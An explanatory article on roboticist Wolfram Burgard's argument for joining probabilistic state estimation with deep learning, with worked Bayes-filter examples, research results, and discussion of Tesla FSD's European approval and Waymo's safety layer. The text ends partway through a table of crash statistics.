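# Wolfram Burgard on combining probabilistic models with deep learning in robotics

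## What are the two approaches that Burgard wants to combine?

Wolfram Burgard, a roboticist and professor of computer science at the University of Technology Nuremberg, has argued in talks and interviews that robots need a combination of probabilistic robotics and deep learning. In probabilistic robotics, the robot's software represents its uncertainty as probabilities and uses them to estimate the robot's situation and choose actions. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which learn a task from large amounts of example data.

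Burgard is best known for his work on the probabilistic approach, and he wrote the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005) with Sebastian Thrun and Dieter Fox. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists him at the University of Freiburg from 1999 to 2022, when he moved to Nuremberg. While at Freiburg, he was also vice president for automated driving technology and machine learning at the Toyota Research Institute in California, from January 2019 to March 2021.

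### Why a robot has to estimate

In the abstract of a 2021 talk, *Probabilistic and Deep Learning Approaches for Robot Navigation and Autonomous Driving*, Burgard starts from the premise that no sensors or actuators (the motors and other parts that move a robot) are perfect. The textbook lists more sources of uncertainty. A camera cannot see through a wall, its readings contain noise, and a broken sensor can be very hard to detect. Motors wear out and respond imprecisely. Homes and highways change unpredictably, especially where there are people. Thrun and colleagues also count the software as a source of uncertainty, because its model of the world is only approximate and a robot that must react in real time often has to rely on approximate calculations.

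Steering a robot around a building would be fairly easy if its exact position and that of every obstacle were known, but no sensor measures these directly. State estimation means inferring such hidden quantities from noisy sensor data. The probabilistic approach keeps a probability for every possible answer instead of a single best guess.

The textbook's example is a robot in a corridor with three identical doors. The robot has a map but not its position on it, so at first every position is equally probable. Then its sensor detects a door. The probability now peaks at the three doors, and a little remains everywhere else because the sensor may have been wrong. As the robot drives on, the peaks move with it, and they flatten because the wheels are imprecise. When the sensor detects another door, only one of the three candidate positions fits both detections well, and most of the probability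 gathers there.

### The Bayes filter

The rule behind this example is the Bayes filter. It updates the distribution over states after each movement and each measurement, in two lines:

$$\overline{bel}(x_t) = \int p(x_t \mid u_t, x_{t-1})\; bel(x_{t-1})\; dx_{t-1}$$

$$bel(x_t) = \eta\; p(z_t \mid x_t)\; \overline{bel}(x_t)$$

- $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, for instance the robot's position and heading.
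- $u_t$ is the latest control, such as a command to drive forward, and $z_t$ is the latest measurement.
- $bel(x_{t-1})$ is the "belief" from the step before, a technical term for the probability of each possible state given all the data so far.
- $p(x_t \mid u_t, x_{t-1})$ is the motion model: how probable it is that this control takes the robot from the earlier state to the new one.
- $\overline{bel}(x_t)$ is the predicted belief, after the movement but before the measurement. The integral adds up all the ways of arriving at $x_t$.
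- $p(z_t \mid x_t)$ is the sensor model: how probable this measurement would be if $x_t$ were the true state.
- $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

The first line makes a prediction and the second corrects it. Thrun and colleagues give a simple example in which a robot has to find out whether a door is open. Its camera reports "open" for 60% of open doors and, wrongly, for 20% of closed ones. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the door is open, and a first report of "open" raises it to 0.75.

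The robot now pushes the door, which stays open if it was open and opens with probability 0.8 if it was closed. The predicted probability that the door is open is therefore 0.75 plus 0.8 of the remaining 0.25, or 0.95. The camera then reports "open" again. The correction multiplies 0.95 by 0.6 and the remaining 0.05 by 0.2, giving 0.57 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.983 and 0.017. The textbook warns against simply treating the door as open at this point (keeping only the most probable answer, or "argmax"), and compares the situation to an autopilot with a 0.983 chance of not crashing. If a collision is serious enough, the 1.7% chance that the door is closed should still influence what the robot does.

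The two lines are general, and the details specific to doors or corridors come from three distributions that somebody has to supply: the initial belief, the motion model and the sensor model. These are explicit models, which means people write them down and can inspect them. Anyone who doubts the door estimate can look up the 0.6 and the 0.2 and test them against the camera's readings.

Computing with a whole distribution takes more work than computing with one guess. Exact calculation is infeasible except in simple cases, so programmers approximate the belief with bell curves, a grid or a large set of samples. The filter also relies on the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. People walking past a robot violate this assumption if the state describes only the robot's position. According to the textbook, Bayes filters tolerate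 such violations surprisingly well in practice. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1999) provided good early evidence of this in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*. They added a step for coping with crowds that block the sensors for long periods, and ran the method on two robots that guided visitors through museums.

### SLAM: estimating the map as well

The corridor robot had a map. In SLAM, short for simultaneous localization and mapping, it has none, and must build one while working out where it is on it. The principle does not change, but the state grows. The software now estimates

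$$p(x_t, m \mid z_{1:t}, u_{1:t}),$$

the joint probability of the robot's current position $x_t$ and the map $m$, given all measurements and controls up to now. Position and heading on a flat floor come to three numbers. A map with tens of thousands of features can push the total past 100,000. The software must also decide whether a landmark is new or one it has recorded before, and the number of possible combinations of such decisions grows exponentially with time.

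Estimating position and map together lets a robot improve its estimates of landmarks it cannot currently see. As the robot explores, its position becomes less certain, and each landmark it records inherits that uncertainty. If it then returns to the first landmark, whose location is well established, its own position becomes clear again. The estimates of the other landmarks improve too, because much of their error came from the uncertainty about the robot's position. This follows from the correlations in the joint distribution and doesn't need a special rule.

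### What a deep network learns instead

A deep network is a calculation arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output for each example with the desired output and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. To train a network to tell whether a door is open, engineers would collect thousands of pictures labeled "open" or "closed", but they would not have to describe what an open door looks like. Whatever the network learns about doors is spread across its weights, so a person could not look up a counterpart to the 0.6 and the 0.2.

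Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, describe deep learning as replacing programming with training. Choosing the network, error measure, training procedure and data takes the place of writing a solution in a programming language. Their main example is image classification, where deep learning outperformed every earlier hand-programmed solution while requiring much less knowledge of the problem.

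### Learned module, end-to-end learning, foundation model

"Deep learning in robots" can mean several arrangements, which people often confuse. In driving, for example, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic modular stack as a chain of separate parts that locate the car on a map, detect objects, predict how they will move, plan a path, and operate the steering and brakes. Any of these parts may use machine learning. A car that recognizes pedestrians with a deep network still has a modular stack, and engineers can test or replace the pedestrian detector without changing the rest.

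End-to-end learning replaces the separate stages with one network that takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so an error in the steering can change how the network processes the camera image. In 2016 the chipmaker NVIDIA showed a network that steered from camera images alone, though only in fairly simple highway driving. Tesla's driver-assistance software switched to a single network in 2024. Some end-to-end designs keep recognizable stages for perception, prediction and planning but train them jointly, so the distinction between the two approaches is not always sharp.

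A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. The term doesn't specify where in the robot's software the network sits. NVIDIA's 2016 network was end-to-end but not a foundation model, while a language model that helps a robot guess where to look in an unfamiliar building is a foundation model inside a larger system. Vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and output movements, are both end-to-end and foundation models. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer et al., 2025), whose eleven authors include Burgard, explains that developers encode movements as text tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes, so that the model learns to produce actions the way it produces words.

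Whether a system is modular or end-to-end matters when combining learning with a Bayes filter. A modular stack has an obvious place for the filter, between the network that interprets the sensor data and the planning software, but a single network that maps camera images to steering commands does not.

### How the two compared in 2018

Burgard also co-wrote a 2018 paper with Sünderhauf and nine others. It contains a table headed "Models vs. Deep Learning", which is paraphrased below.

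| | Physics-based models | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Explicit; based on or inspired by physics | Implicit; in the network's structure and weights |
| Generality | Broad, since physics is universal | Only the trained regime; risk of overfitting |
| Robustness | Small basin of convergence; needs good models and good estimates | Large basin of convergence; very robust in the trained regime |
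| Data needs | Very low; data serve only to fit the model to the system | High; collecting training data takes much effort |
| Computation | Efficient in a local regime | Very efficient after training |

The paper grew out of a 2016 workshop whose speakers and organizers contributed their own opinions, and one passage uses "I". Burgard therefore put his name to the table but may not have drafted it.

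Its left-hand column also needs care, because it describes models of physics, that is, the mass, shape and friction of objects and the forces between them. Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug across a table. Newton's laws get a good mark for generality because they hold for every mug. But to use them, the software needs this mug's weight and its friction on this table, and has to keep track of both as things change. If the friction value is wrong, the predicted movement is wrong too, which is why Sünderhauf and colleagues call such systems brittle, especially when the robot has to touch things. The "small basin of convergence" is a related weakness. A calculation that improves an estimate step by step can settle on a wrong answer unless it starts close to the right one.

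This applies only in part to the probabilistic models in Burgard's textbook. Thrun and colleagues presented probabilistic robotics as a remedy for older methods that depended on accurate models, and said that it needs less accuracy because it takes model error into account. The localization method that Fox and colleagues used in the museums could find the robot's position from scratch and recover after losing it, so its basin was not small. Other versions fit the table better, such as the extended Kalman filter, which represents the belief as a single bell curve and, according to the textbook, works only while the uncertainty stays fairly small. Explicit methods can also lack an adequate description of the robot's surroundings. As Billard and colleagues note, classic state estimation was developed in orderly industrial settings and struggles with open country, or with the variety of objects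 in an ordinary home.

The approach in the right-hand column also has a weakness, which is that it can fail outside its "trained regime". One reason is that the last layer of a typical image classifier divides a total score of one among the classes that appeared in training. There is no share for "none of these", so an object of an unknown kind gets one of the known labels, sometimes with a high score, and a robot may then act on that label. The scores are also not calibrated probabilities. Robots face a further difficulty because unfamiliar surroundings can change which actions are possible and how things respond to them, as well as what the camera sees, as *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) points out.

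The other problem with deep learning in 2018 was how much data it needed. Sünderhauf and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that learned a very simple task, reaching for a target, by trial and error. Learning took around 50 million steps, which ran in 24 hours in simulation on a computing cluster. They calculated that the real arm would have needed 53 days without a break.

Broader training has since let networks handle a wider range of situations. The robot model in *Qwen-VLA* (2026), for instance, picked up a toy duck although its pretraining had included no such object. But networks still do worse on tasks unlike their training data. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve vision-language-action models, which scored an average of 32.9% on tasks that resembled the training data and 7.2% on tasks that did not.

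## How does he propose to join them?

Burgard set out the combination most fully in *Probabilistic and Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation and Automated Driving* (2023), the slides for a talk in Nuremberg. Roughly, neural networks would interpret the sensor data, and probabilistic methods would combine the results with other information to estimate the state. This requires the networks to supply reliable probabilities to the rest of the software. The slides are short bullet points, so most of the detailed reasoning comes from papers he wrote with others.

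### Which part does what

Burgard's slides include a diagram of a self-driving car's modular stack, with boxes for sensors, interpretation, mapping, localization, the map, prediction, planning, control and actuators. He shows it several times, under the headings "Probabilistic-Robotics-Based" and "Deep-Learning-Based", and follows each with examples.

His probabilistic examples are localization and mapping. For localization, he describes the omniMove, a factory vehicle listed at 11 metric tons, which uses its safety scanners to find its position to within millimeters, even when things around it move. For mapping, he describes pose-graph SLAM, which represents the robot's path as a series of positions linked by measurements of one position from another, and looks for the positions that make all the measurements together most probable.

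The deep learning examples are about interpreting sensor data. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel or laser point with a class such as "road" or "car". Panoptic tracking also separates individual objects and follows them over time. Burgard's examples thus use networks to identify what is around the car and probabilistic methods to work out where the car is. Neither set of examples covers prediction, planning or control, although Burgard defines action in probabilistic robotics as "utility optimization", or choosing the action with the best expected result.

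Between the two sets of examples he discusses high-definition (HD) maps, which record lanes, signs and other details of the road. He lists many uses for them, from perception to control, and then their problems:

- They are expensive to acquire and to update.
- They depend on assumptions about which features will be available. A map of lane markings is little help where the markings have worn away.
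- The software has to detect changes since the mapping, such as a moved lane.
- Methods developed for one setting have to work in another ("domain adaptation").
- There is an "L5 barrier". Level 5 is a car that can drive itself anywhere, so Burgard presumably means that a car that needs an HD map can't drive where nobody has made one.

An HD map is an explicit model, so these are costs of the probabilistic side.

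### His closing points

On the last slide, Burgard makes four points about combining probabilistic models with deep learning. The first is that deep learning "is taking over more and more tasks", a trend for which he states no limit.

He then writes that probabilistic state estimation "still plays an important role". The slide gives no reason, but the 2018 paper he wrote with Sünderhauf and colleagues does. If a network could reliably estimate its own uncertainty, a robot could treat the network like any other sensor. Established Bayesian techniques could then combine the network's output with prior knowledge and other measurements, or accumulate evidence over time, none of which a network that labels single images does by itself.

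To join the two, he says, deep learning needs "properly calibrated likelihoods". A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A likelihood is the kind of probability that the Bayes filter takes from its sensor model.

Finally, Burgard writes that good solutions without argmax operations anywhere in the stack are lacking. A robot must eventually choose one action, since it cannot turn both left and right. But if a part early in the stack makes the choice, the planner cannot weigh the discarded possibilities against the consequences of a mistake.

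### A kitchen or an office

A small calculation shows why calibration and argmax matter. A robot is equally likely to be in a kitchen or an office. Its camera network favors the kitchen, and then a laser scan favors the office by 9 to 1. To combine them, the software multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{image, scan})}{P(\text{office} \mid \text{image, scan})} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{p(\text{image} \mid \text{kitchen})}{p(\text{image} \mid \text{office})} \times \frac{1}{9}$$

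The result depends on what the network contributes to the middle term.

| Network's contribution | Odds for the kitchen after the scan | Probability of the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident odds of 99 to 1 | 99 to 9 | 92% |
| Calibrated odds of 4 to 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Only the label "kitchen", treated as certain | No chance left for the office | 100% |

With the calibrated odds, the robot correctly concludes that it is probably in the office. With the overconfident odds, it remains fairly sure it is in the kitchen. With the bare label, neither the scan nor any later measurement can change the robot's belief, because the office's probability is zero and multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

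The calculation assumes that the network trained on equal numbers of kitchens and offices. A classifier outputs the probability of a room given the image, while the filter needs the probability of the image given the room, and the two sets of odds are equal only if the training classes were balanced. If the training set had contained nine kitchens for every office, the software would have to divide the network's 4 to 1 odds by nine, and the image would favor the office.

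The other assumption is that the measurements are independent once the room is known. This is reasonable for a camera and a laser, but less so for successive images from one camera. If the robot looks at the same stove for ten frames and multiplies odds of 4 to 1 ten times, it gets odds of more than a million to one, even though the frames after the first added little information. A network can therefore be well calibrated on single images and still make the filter overconfident.

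Argmax is less harmful if the software has the labels' error rates. The door detector in Burgard's textbook also reports only "open" or "closed", and the filter still works because it has the detector's error rates. If the room network's labels were right 80% of the time for both rooms, the software could treat the label "kitchen" as 4-to-1 evidence for a kitchen and get the same 31%. But it would then give a blurred picture of a table as much weight as a sharp picture of a stove.

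### Segmentation with uncertainties

The slides' example of joining the two approaches is a network that labels street scenes and estimates its uncertainty for every pixel. Burgard and three colleagues described it in *Uncertainty-aware Panoptic Segmentation* (Sirohi, Marvi et al., 2022). Panoptic segmentation gives each pixel a class and separates countable objects, such as one car from the next.

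Where an ordinary classifier divides a total of one among the classes, Sirohi and colleagues convert each raw score into an amount of "evidence" for its class, which cannot be negative. Adding one to the evidence for class $c$ gives $\alpha_c$. With $C$ classes, the probability $p_c$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{c} \alpha_c.$$

Suppose there are two classes. With no evidence for either, both have a probability of 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. Evidence of 3 for one class and 0 for the other gives $\alpha$ values of 4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.4. Evidence of 39 and 9 gives the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 0.04. The method can therefore distinguish a pixel with little evidence from one with plenty of mixed evidence. It also needs only one run of the network per image, whereas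 some other methods need many runs and are too slow for driving.

The researchers trained the network on 2,562 images from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, and tested it on 500 others. They also tested it, without further training, on the Indian Driving dataset, where lanes and sidewalks are often missing. The table compares it with EfficientPS, the network on which they built it, and with EfficientPS after temperature scaling. This simpler method divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen on separate images to make the probabilities more realistic. (In the kitchen example, dividing by about 3.3 would turn 99 to 1 into 4 to 1.)

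| Result in % | EfficientPS | With temperature scaling | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic quality, Cityscapes (higher is better) | 63.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| Panoptic calibration error, Cityscapes | 25.9 | 24.2 | 19.3 |
| Panoptic calibration error, Indian Driving | 40.0 | 35.7 | 33.0 |
| Calibration error of the top class probability, Cityscapes | 12.3 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Calibration error of the top class probability, Indian Driving | 19.7 | 11.5 | 5.7 |

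A calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The panoptic version, which the group invented, uses $1-u$ as the confidence and also accounts for whether the network separated the objects correctly. The evidential network did best on both datasets by that measure, though 33% is still a large error. But a Bayes filter works with class probabilities, so the last two rows are closer to what Burgard asks for. In those rows, temperature scaling was slightly better on familiar streets, and the evidential network was much better on unfamiliar ones.

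*ProPanDL* (2023), a paper on a competing family of networks, criticizes the group's measures for evaluating only total uncertainty. A robot's uncertainty may be low about whether it sees cars but high about where one ends and the next begins, and a single number does not separate the two.

The evidential network also uses an argmax in its last stage, which keeps only the most probable label for each pixel, along with the uncertainty. Planning software could therefore tell that the label "road" is doubtful, but not whether the alternative was a sidewalk or a car.

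The slides also show a version for laser scanners. In *Uncertainty-aware LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation* (2022), the same four researchers used the network's uncertainties and probabilities to find doubtful points and relabel them. This raised panoptic quality from 57.3% to 58.0%, but it also made the class probabilities less reliable, raising their calibration error from 2.7% to 7.1%.

### Using the uncertainties

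*uPLAM* (Sirohi, Büscher and Burgard, 2024) completes the combination by using the segmentation uncertainties in a map and a particle filter, a sample-based Bayes filter.

To make the map, they averaged the evidence from successive measurements of each 10-centimeter cell. For comparison, they made a second map by multiplying the probabilities from an ordinary network. Both maps matched a hand-labeled map about equally well, with overlap scores of 54.6% and 54.1%, but the first had a calibration error of 3.0% and the second 37.0%. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, and multiplying the results of overlapping views, as in the stove example, probably increased that overconfidence.

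To locate the car, the filter compared the car's current view with the map at each of 100 sample positions and gave more weight to positions where the two matched. Making uncertain cells count for less reduced the mean position error from 0.28 to 0.20 meters. Adding traffic signs and lights as landmarks reduced it further, to 0.18 meters. The heading error did not improve.

This is direct evidence that a network's uncertainties can help a Bayes filter, but the test was limited. The map came from the same 2.73-kilometer drive on which the researchers tested localization, and they simulated the errors in the car's motion data. The filter's weights came from a formula that exaggerates differences in how well the views match, not from calibrated likelihoods. The researchers set the strength of this exaggeration to 10 after trying several values. Lowering it to 5 raised the final error from 0.18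 to 0.29 meters, a bigger difference than the uncertainties had made.

*Perception Matters* (Prasanna, Honerkamp et al., 2024), another paper Burgard co-wrote, studies robots that search simulated apartments for an object. In its survey of earlier systems, success rates were on average 25.8 percentage points lower with a real recognition network than with perfect labels. Many of those systems used only the latest or most probable label. Burgard and his colleagues instead calibrated the probabilities by temperature scaling and averaged them over time, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The robot declared the object found only when it was within a meter of it and the uncertainty on the map was low. This narrowed the gap without retraining the networks. However, the learned policy that steered the robot still received a map with one color for the target and another for obstacles, so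 it had to act on labels.

More recent work by Burgard and his colleagues joins learned and probabilistic parts in other ways. In *Articulated Object Estimation in the Wild*, Werby, Büchner and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot to learn how doors and drawers move by watching a person use them. Learned networks find the person's hand, pick out nearby objects and track points on them through the video. A factor graph, a set of equations linking the unknown quantities to the measurements, then finds the single hinge or sliding axis that best explains how all the points moved. The factor graph contributes the knowledge that a door's points move together around one axis.

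The researchers recorded 414 interactions in four settings with a moving camera, and their system outperformed both classical and learned alternatives. At least two of these were designed for isolated objects, so the researchers had to adapt them to the videos. The point tracker outputs each point's position and whether it is visible, and the software discards points that are hidden for too long. The system therefore combines the two approaches without the calibrated likelihoods that Burgard called for.

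He also co-authored *OGScene3D* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 3D map that stores estimates of how reliable its object labels are. A system from outside his group comes closer to the program on his closing slide. In *Integrating Deep RL and Bayesian Inference for ObjectNav in Mobile Robotics* (2026), a detector's calibrated probabilities update a Bayesian map of where the target might be, and a learned policy chooses actions from that map. The policy receives the belief itself, without an argmax in between. However, the robot starts with a map of free space and obstacles, and the calibration used a general collection of photographs.

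### The end-to-end objection

All of this assumes a modular stack, and supporters of end-to-end learning object that fixed interfaces between modules discard information. A detector might send the planning software "pedestrian, 90%" with a position and a speed. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone, that detail is lost because the message has no field for it, and calibrating the 90% doesn't recover it. A single network could learn to use the detail, since nobody has decided in advance what its layers can pass to one another.

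The 2018 paper contains a reply, which should be attributed to the group rather than to Burgard himself. Sünderhauf and colleagues ask what a network with unlimited data and computing power would learn if it had to track a quadcopter. If the Bayes filter captures the structure of the problem, the network would learn some kind of Bayes filter, and engineers might as well use the filter directly. If the network did better, it would have found structure that the filter lacks, and researchers should want to know what that structure was.

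This is a good argument for understanding how a solution works, but a weaker one for modular robots. A company that only wants the best tracker could keep the better network without understanding it. But real networks have limited data, which favors the filter because it doesn't have to learn what its designers already know. Even if the filter is the right structure, someone still has to supply its motion and sensor models.

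The group argues for splitting problems into parts and using whichever method suits each one, which deals with that last difficulty. People understand some parts, such as sorting a list, well enough to program them, while networks do better at others, such as classifying images. The parts can also train together. The paper cites a quadcopter tracker by Jonschkowski and colleagues that keeps the Bayes filter but learns its motion and sensor models. The error in the final estimate passes back through the filter to adjust those models. This training keeps the interface between the parts but can change what the network sends across it.

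In their 2018 paper, Sünderhauf and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which a robot did better when training ignored the boundaries between modules. Many took this as evidence against modules in general. Sünderhauf's group suggests other explanations for the result, that the network overfitted or that the original division was poor. But they concede that even a correct division may exclude the best solution, in which case the objection stands. They suspect that every task has some best division but do not show how to find it. The paper's section on simulation, however, describes the hope of robots that learn "directly from pixels to torques", so the eleven authors did not present a united case for modules.

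End-to-end systems can also represent uncertainty. *UncAD* (2025) describes an end-to-end driving system that estimates the uncertainty of the map it builds and uses that estimate in planning. So wanting probabilities throughout the stack is not in itself a reason to prefer separate modules.

Burgard is not known to have discussed end-to-end learning by name. The slides refer to deep learning in general, as does the title of his 2022 workshop talk, *Probabilistic Robotics In the age of Deep Learning*. The dblp page *Wolfram Burgard* lists a 2025 paper with "End-to-End" in its title, but that paper presents a method for matching camera images to laser maps and is not about how to organize a robot's software.

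## Do explicit models make robots more reliable and easier to explain?

People who argue for explicit models often treat two claims as one. The first is that robots with such models fail less often, or at least in ways that engineers can foresee. The second is that people can find out afterward why the robot did what it did. A machine can have one of these properties without the other. A robot vacuum that turns around whenever it bumps into something is easy to explain but may clean badly, while a chess network can beat every human although nobody can say exactly why it chose a particular move.

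Burgard discussed reliability and explainability in a 2024 interview. The 2025 roadmap for AI in robotics, which he co-wrote, takes a firmer position on both than he did in the interview.

### Measuring uncertainty

Burgard told Jazzyear, a Chinese technology outlet, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing that it is crucial to measure uncertainty continuously, because even the most advanced foundation models cannot eliminate failures (Tian, 2024, *Interview with Roboticist Wolfram Burgard*). He said that deep networks do very well on specific datasets, but that the real world is often too complex for them and sensors fail. People also handle uncertainty badly, and in bad weather they often underestimate the risk and drive too fast.

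This supports measuring uncertainty, but not necessarily explicit models, since a network can estimate its own uncertainty, as the one Burgard's group built for street scenes does. Measuring uncertainty also helps only when the robot has some sign of trouble. A robot that detects a dirty camera lens can slow down or call for help, but one that is confidently wrong will carry on. Burgard credited probabilistic methods with a revolution in localization, but said that "we're still not robust enough in this area" and that deep networks could help.

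### The roadmap's argument

Billard and colleagues go further. Aude Billard led the writing of their roadmap, and Burgard is one of ten co-authors who contributed to the text and approved it. The paper does not identify who wrote which part, so the argument is one he endorsed but may not have devised. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system based only on machine learning is prone to failures that nobody can predict beforehand or fully explain afterward. The paper's example is the "hallucinations" of language models, which make up false statements.
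2. Most future robots will work where failures can hurt people, for instance in traffic or in close contact with humans.
3. No regulator would approve such robots unless their behavior is predictable, they meet performance guarantees, and people can explain and correct their failures. Deep learning without explicit models cannot currently offer this.
4. Robots should therefore combine learning with prior knowledge about themselves and their surroundings, and with control methods that have provable guarantees.

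A control method calculates motor commands from equations of motion. For some methods, engineers can prove that a drone pushed off course by a gust will return to its path. Billard and colleagues suggest that a drone with the agility of a bird would need both learning to improve the model of the airflow and control methods to guarantee stable flight.

They also list ways of building such knowledge into a network. Training can penalize the network for breaking a theoretical constraint, or for estimating an implausible mass or stiffness. In grasping, a network can propose a first solution that a model-based algorithm then refines. A penalty during training only discourages violations, while some other methods guarantee that the resulting movements are stable.

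A Bayes filter provides none of these guarantees, and its most probable answer can be wrong. The roadmap's argument about reliability therefore supports control theory more directly than it supports the probabilistic robotics Burgard is known for.

Another of the paper's examples is a robot that pours chemicals in a laboratory. It needs to know what happens when an acid is mixed with a base, and Billard and colleagues say that it must represent this knowledge explicitly to reason about the consequences of pouring. The software could, for example, check a table of dangerous reactions before every step. A language model would probably also give the right answer about acids and bases, and neither would help if a bottle had the wrong label, but a chemist can check the table line by line before the robot starts work.

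The chemistry example is an illustration, not an experiment, and it is a favorable case because people wrote down the rules of chemistry long ago. The authors say that a robot working around humans would need a model of what people may do and how they may interpret its actions, and that this model can become more complicated than the model of the robot itself. The knowledge that matters most for safety near people may therefore be the hardest to write down.

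### When the model is wrong

A guarantee holds only if the model behind it is right. Braking is a simple case. Ignoring the time before the brakes act, a car traveling at speed $v$ needs the distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ describes the friction between tires and road. At 80 km/h, a typical dry-road value of 0.7 gives 36 meters. If the planning software always keeps 40 meters clear, it is possible to prove that the car will stop in time. On ice, where $\mu$ may be 0.1, the car needs about 252 meters. The mathematics of the proof is still correct, but the car hits whatever is in front of it.

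If the designers assumed ice everywhere, the car would always have to keep 252 meters clear, which would make it useless in a city. They could instead have the software estimate the friction during driving and slow the car when the estimate is uncertain. Burgard recommends this kind of continuous measurement. The safety guarantee would then hold only with some probability. If the software estimates a 1% chance of ice and ignores it, the car is safe 99% of the time only if ice is actually present in about 1% of such cases.

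The explicit model does have an advantage here, because anyone who reads the software can find the 0.7 and ask whether it holds in winter. In a network trained only on summer roads, the same assumption would be hidden in the weights.

Billard and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator's model of a robot can be too simple, that conditions can vary more than any model captures, and that the physics can be wrong, especially for contact forces and soft surfaces. They raise these problems as an obstacle to training robots in simulation, but the problems apply equally to a proof that uses the same equations.

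### What regulators have approved

The premise about regulators is a prediction, which events in Europe have since tested. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and highways while a driver watches. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for the approval, describes the core of the system as a neural network that imitates good human driving, and states that this makes the system incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

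Tesla therefore asked for exemptions that would, among other things, let the car start maneuvers by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel and sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic. The legal basis was Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, which lets a member state approve technology for which no harmonized rules exist, as heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains.

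The RDW based its decision on tests and statistics. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it examined the system for more than 18 months, carried out over 1,000 test runs, used data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving and had its own experts review Tesla's analysis. It also requires monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. The document does not mention any proof of how the network will behave or any explanation of how it makes decisions.

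If the roadmap means that regulators will insist on proofs or explainable networks, the Dutch approval contradicts it. But the approval is for a car with a responsible driver, who has to make up for any guarantee the network lacks. In April, the RDW said the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems" because the driver is strictly monitored, but by June it was describing the system as "at least as safe".

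Driver monitoring can fail too. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted while using the system in the United States. Owners have fooled the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. The RDW says that the American and European versions are not comparable, but outsiders cannot easily check this because Tesla asked for the Dutch assessment to be confidential. The European Transport Safety Council wrote to ministers in June that no public evidence supported the RDW's safety claim.

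US authorities are also investigating the American version. One investigation concerns cars that ran red lights. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) describes the other, which concerns degraded cameras and whether the system warns the driver about them. This is close to what Burgard meant by measuring uncertainty, because software that does not detect that its view is poor cannot hand control to the driver in time.

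Several other governments have followed the Dutch. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) counted nearly a dozen countries by late November, and Popa had earlier reported that the first five accepted the Dutch certificate without tests of their own. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population. The system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, may go to a vote on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

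Skeptical regulators have asked more about the car's behavior than about how the network works. Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* describes correspondence in which a Swedish official was "quite surprised" that the system could speed and a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on icy roads. The Finnish official's question is about the same false assumption as in the braking example, and anyone can ask it without understanding the network.

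### A driverless car with a safety layer

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so they are closer to the robots the roadmap covers. The US federal government does not approve vehicles in advance. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the authorities check them once they are on the road, although states such as California require permits. Waymo's service is therefore weaker evidence of what a regulator will accept beforehand, but its cars combine learned and explicit parts.

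Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model that is trained end to end. Its components pass each other learned representations that people cannot read, but the model also outputs objects and road layouts in a form that other software can check. A separate layer then examines every path the model proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), these checks are "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", and the layer can stop a dangerous plan.

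Waymo's reasons resemble the roadmap's. Its head of onboard software told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo competes with makers of end-to-end systems, so it has an interest in making this argument. It also calls its safety layer "AI-based", which suggests that not all of the checks are provable. The rest of the system has come to rely more on learning, as Waymo has replaced many small modules with fewer, larger models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", can determine what is relevant.

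### How safe the cars are

The main figures come from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organization (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), and from the companies and the RDW themselves.

| Who produced the figures | System | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, IIHS | Waymo, no driver | About 50 million miles, 2021–2024, against human drivers in the same areas and years | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police |
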